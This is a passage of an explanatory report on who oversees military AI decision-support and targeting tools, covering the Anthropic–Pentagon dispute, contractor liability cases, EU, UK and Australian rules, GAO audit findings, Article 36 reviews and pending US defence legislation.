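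No test can settle a moral objection, such as Anthropic's to mass surveillance. Lin and Thayer both accept that a company need not sell to the Pentagon, so the disagreement is about control after the sale. Limits on use seem fair if the buyer knows them before signing and has time to find a replacement. Anthropic's two written bans meet both conditions. Having to phone the company for an exception, as Michael describes it, would not be fair, because a commander could be left waiting for an executive to answer. An analysis in Lawfare also concedes that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government, but it finds serious legal problems with what Hegseth and Trump did.

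Neither principle justifies punishing a supplier for asking questions. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael counted it against Anthropic that the executive had asked about the operation. Suppliers who know this may keep quiet about misuse or hide a weakness, since the penalty could be large. Anthropic gave evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon's fear of a sabotaged update is reasonable in principle, but it applies to every maker of opaque models. Testing each version and keeping a second supplier ready would reduce the risk from all of them. Hegseth's own strategy calls for systems with parts that the Pentagon can replace quickly.

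### Liability for unlawful harm

A supplier that gives false test results can lose its contract. If it knowingly lied to get paid, it may also owe three times the government's losses under the US False Claims Act. Victims have a much harder time getting compensation, because American law bars most claims against the government over combat in wartime, and contractors share some of this protection.

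The main defence for contractors comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. His father sued the manufacturer over the hatch's design. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met:

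- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Language models fit the first two conditions badly, because the Pentagon buys a general product that it did not design, and nobody can trace a precise requirement through a learned model. An integrator may have a better defence for a particular setting, such as a detection threshold, if the armed force specifically approved it. Disclosure helps a supplier meet the third condition. Anthropic gave the kind of warning this condition requires when it told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. But the condition covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose.

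Another line of cases protects suppliers even more broadly. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. It reasoned that the government owes no duty of care to people its forces attack in combat, and that letting them sue the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

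Criminal liability is unlikely too. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. Under the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for a crime is liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, so selling a carelessly made product isn't enough.

If American forces had carried out the market strike and the integrator had been a private company, the traders' families would therefore have had little chance of getting compensation from the company in an American court. The *Boyle* defence would protect the company only if the army had approved the lower threshold and the company had disclosed any danger it knew about. If the company had chosen the threshold alone and told nobody, that defence should fail, but a court that followed *Koohi* could still dismiss the case because the deaths happened in combat.

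## Who can check the armed forces' use of these systems?

American courts seldom hear claims about deaths in combat, so most checks on military software have to come from other bodies. Civilian AI regulators employ people who understand the technology, but they usually have no power over the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes any AI system sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The Act's rules on risk management, logging and human oversight therefore cover software that screens job applicants but not a tool used only to rank targets.

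The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for excluding military AI. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and international law is, in the EU's view, the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. There is also a practical reason, since a civilian inspector would need a security clearance and access to secret operations. But the law of war sets duties for states without appointing anyone to inspect their software, so leaving the subject to international law means, in practice, leaving it to each defence ministry.

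The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on how people use a system. If police borrow a military image detector to search a crowd, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same product to hospitals and armies must make it comply with the Act, although the armies' use stays excluded. An army that buys such a product may benefit from documents the company wrote for civilian customers, but these won't show how well it works on a battlefield. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, leaves out national defence altogether.

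The remaining checks vary widely in what they can see and whether they can stop anything.

| Check | Access to information | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Senior Officer (Britain) | Evidence from projects in the officer's own organisation | Can withhold acceptance when AI changes hands or comes from an ally; does not certify systems |
| Accountable Officer (Australia) | Risks and limits that the previous officer must pass on | Chooses how people control the system; the policy sets out no specific power to suspend it |
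| Responsible AI Division (Pentagon) | Largely what the services and agencies share | None of its own; offers guidance and tools |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Pentagon records and staff, including classified material | None; makes recommendations |
| Lawyers who review new weapons | Design, intended use and test results from the project | Depends on national rules; can be decisive before purchase |
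| US Congress | Briefings, documents and sworn testimony | Can ban a use or refuse money, but only by passing a law |
| UN and summit meetings | What states choose to share | None |

### Responsible officers in Britain and Australia

Britain's seventeen Responsible AI Senior Officers must make sure that their organisations have suitable procedures, training and ways to pass serious risks upwards. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Despite their title, the officers do not build, test, certify or approve AI systems, and they are not responsible for whether a particular system is safe to deploy.

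Each officer submits an annual statement, with evidence that an auditor could check. The statement can be accurate and still contain little information about a given tool. In the earlier target-ranking example, an officer could truthfully report that the organisation runs user trials and keeps its model cards up to date, while analysts at one headquarters accept nearly everything the tool proposes. Someone has to measure what those analysts do to find that out.

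The ministry's October 2025 report on the statements called its implementation of responsible AI "formative". It concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity, and that most organisations understood where they were using AI. A minority said they were not yet using it. Turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses was an "ongoing task", and organisations wanted more consistent contract terms for suppliers.

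These findings are a self-assessment by the people who run the governance. The published summary does not name any system or give the number of projects that officers had questioned, changed or halted. It includes a promise to carry out "the report's recommendations" but does not list them. Parliament can use the summary to ask better questions, but cannot tell from it whether any dangerous system had been stopped. The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members include academics, industry experts and critics, provides some outside challenge, but it can only advise. It had met ten times since 2021.

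The most promising idea in the report is to appoint responsible AI officers at working level, just as units already have people who handle safety and accidents. They would collect reports of AI incidents and pass them to the senior officer. A local officer with a duty to follow up such reports might have got the 2019 correction about the Minab school into the targeting database, if that officer could deal with the database's owner as well as the AI team.

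The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), published in March 2026, assign responsibility by capability, not by organisation. At every stage, one identifiable official is the Accountable Officer, who may delegate work but remains accountable for the system. When a system moves from purchase into service, for example, the outgoing officer must document the transfer and explain the risks, limitations and controls to the incoming one. Everyone else stays accountable for their own contribution, so a buyer who hid a known fault would still be accountable for doing so after handing the system over.

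Having an officer for each system makes it easier in Australia than in Britain to find the person who should answer for a particular tool. But the Australian rules are much less detailed on other points. They call for testing, reviews after incidents and controls in proportion to the risk, but they don't set risk ratings or specify which official must approve each one, as JSP 936 does. They also don't require an annual public statement. The best arrangement would probably combine the Australian officer for each system with the British statement for each organisation.

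Australia's policy also lists the outside bodies that oversee its defence department. Parliamentary committees can hold inquiries, and the Auditor-General reports to Parliament on performance. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the defence intelligence agencies, whose data is often the starting point for target lists. This office can compel officials to produce documents and answer questions, so it can learn far more than a parliamentary committee usually can, but it too can only recommend changes. The Australian Signals Directorate, a large user of data, follows its own AI framework.

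### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The United States formally has more overseers. In 2022 the Pentagon set out 64 tasks, such as producing tools and guidance, to put its principles for responsible AI into practice. It gave its AI office the central role and left most of the execution to the military services and agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for Congress dated 14 October 2026, examined the results. Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 tasks, or 45 per cent, were still incomplete in April 2026, about four years later. This count gives small tasks, such as appointing a contact person, the same weight as large ones.

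The office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, when the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department. That is 126 uses per person, compared with about 38 if every post were filled. The division doesn't have to review every system, because the services do most of the checking themselves, but three people can hardly notice when a service has stopped checking.

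A working council is meant to let the services compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, according to officials, other work took priority. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, officials from four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". For example, the Air Force struggled to get information about other services' practices while setting up its own governance. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter defining its duties.

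GAO also asked project staff in ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are among all 378 cases.

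Besides poor staffing, the division has aims that can conflict. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. Good testing can serve both aims by persuading commanders to use a sound tool, but the aims conflict when a test finds problems close to a deadline. In August 2025 the Pentagon also put the AI office under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering. The office's chief, who previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, now has to persuade one more official before a warning reaches the department's leaders. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". This is true of most faults, since a detector that mislabels lorries is both dangerous and ineffective, but effectiveness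 alone doesn't settle how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's roles and meeting schedule, and deal with its shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but GAO cannot give it orders. GAO has therefore also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. A watchdog can do little when officials stay non-committal. In an earlier evaluation, for example, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the AI office "did not agree or disagree" with its recommendations, though the office supplied a document that allowed inspectors to close one of them.

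### Is a decision support system a weapon?

A legal check before purchase could have more force than an audit several years later. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The requirement binds states that have joined the Protocol, including Britain and Australia. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

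The treaty doesn't define any of the three terms, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover software that only advises people. On the narrow view, a program that ranks targets is more like a map or a radio than a weapon. Maps and radios also help a commander choose a target, but nobody reviews them as weapons. The missile does the harm, and lawyers have already reviewed it. A broad reading would also create an enormous amount of work, because a headquarters uses dozens of programs that influence an attack in some way, including weather forecasting software.

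On the broad view, a "method of warfare" includes the way a force uses its weapons. A program that proposes 37,000 people as possible targets greatly changes how a force uses its missiles, even if the missiles themselves stay the same. A review of a missile assumes that the force will aim it at a lawful target, and the software may make that assumption false. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska has argued for extending reviews to decision support for similar reasons.

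The broad view seems better for tools that identify or rank targets, because their errors can lead directly to an unlawful attack. It is less convincing for a chatbot that drafts travel orders. How closely a tool connects to a weapon also matters. Maven can send an approved target and the fire order straight to an artillery unit, so lawyers could treat that function as part of a weapon system without settling what "method" means. A ministry can also order a review as a matter of policy, without accepting that the treaty requires one.

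A reviewer might approve the target-ranking tool for trained analysts to use on daylight images of farmland if they confirm each target from another source, but refuse to approve attacks that rely on the tool's label alone. Commanders would then be legally bound by limits based on test results. But the review would probably not have caught the old entry in the Minab case unless the lawyers had also asked who keeps the target database up to date.

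Under the Australian policy, the definition affects whether a system gets a formal legal review. Officials must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop or buy AI in a weapon system, so that lawyers can decide whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary. For other AI, staff must still obey the law and consider their legal obligations, but the policy doesn't require them to ask lawyers whether a formal review is needed. A ranking tool that runs on an ordinary office computer could therefore enter service without a formal review.

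Even a good review has limited value as an outside check. The state reviews its own purchase and seldom publishes the result, and the treaty gives no other body the right to see it. Article 36 does not mention software updates, but a sensible state would repeat the review when an update changes what a model can recognise, because the lawyers based their opinion on tests of the old version.

### What Congress has required and proposed

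Congress has the strongest powers of any outside body in the United States. It sets rules for the Pentagon through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy law that it passes every year. The act for fiscal 2026 requires a common method for assessing AI models. A team under the Pentagon's AI chief must write standards for performance, testing and documentation by 1 June 2027 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

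A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000, but a targeting tool used by forty specialists would not, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues also object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The timetable is also slow. The deadline for assessments falls 22 months after the United States began using Maven in the war on Iran, while the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

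The same act created a steering committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own, and the law requires it to meet only once every three months. The deadline for setting it up was in April, but as of 30 June no public document showed that the Pentagon had met it. Another section requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to explain why. This informs legislators of a decision they might otherwise never have heard about, but the requirement doesn't cover software that only recommends a target.

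The act goes further for intelligence agencies in one respect. According to Lawfare, it requires each part of the US intelligence community to track the efficacy, safety and fairness of its AI, among other things. That community includes the agencies that supply imagery and target data to military commands, so this duty could cover errors that arise before the data reaches Maven.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes proposed rules on the use of force in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, a draft of which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would turn the Pentagon's policy on "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase in more detail. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control,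 and the armed forces would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force.

Two other parts of the draft bear even more directly on decision support. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because the Pentagon can learn as much from a lorry that was wrongly put on a target list and removed by an analyst as from one that a missile hit. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, would have to check that the systems covered by the draft work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two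 thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to do many of these tests.

The draft combines these safeguards with an instruction to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. That ban is more relevant to decision support, because a president could personally decide to launch while relying on a target list that software had drawn up. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. Surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to permit, so its contract terms were stricter than the limits Congress seems ready to impose for now.

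By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers released versions on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The new rules will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. The June framework could still change or be dropped before then.

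The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its text of 8 December, has sections on a shared repository for test and evaluation, regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for certain programmes. It also covers DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which are among the few regular accounts of how well American military equipment works. A pilot scheme would try automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. Most of this would help testing in general. An extra test site is useful for testing a drone, but testing a target-ranking tool requires labelled images and available analysts.

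### What states have promised one another

The law of war binds states whatever software they use, but no treaty deals specifically with decision support. The UN's long-running talks are about autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's non-binding resolution of December 2024 covers more than these weapons, but a follow-up a year later mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva in 2026, which do not require anyone to change a system.

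Governments have also made voluntary commitments at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action that both the United States and China endorsed. The Blueprint for Action, from Seoul in 2024, was more specific and affirmed that people remain responsible and accountable for the use of military AI, but China did not endorse it. Support fell further at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The American declaration of 2023, also voluntary, calls for legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

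A voluntary text can still have practical effects if a government turns it into orders for its own staff. The Australian Department of Defence says its policy implements the first two REAIM texts and the American declaration, so Australian officials have to follow rules that began as summit promises. Other states that signed may have done nothing, and no body has the power to check whether they have acted.

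The United States and China have come closest to agreement on the narrow question of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no legal duty, and no inspector checks whether either side follows it.

A broader promise to keep people involved in every military decision made with AI would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether an officer spent an hour reviewing the target or approved it immediately.

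Such a promise would also permit nearly everything that has gone wrong so far, because people were involved in approving the strikes in Gaza and the attack on Minab. To rule out the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described, an agreement would have to specify what the person must know, how long they have to decide, and whether they are free to refuse.
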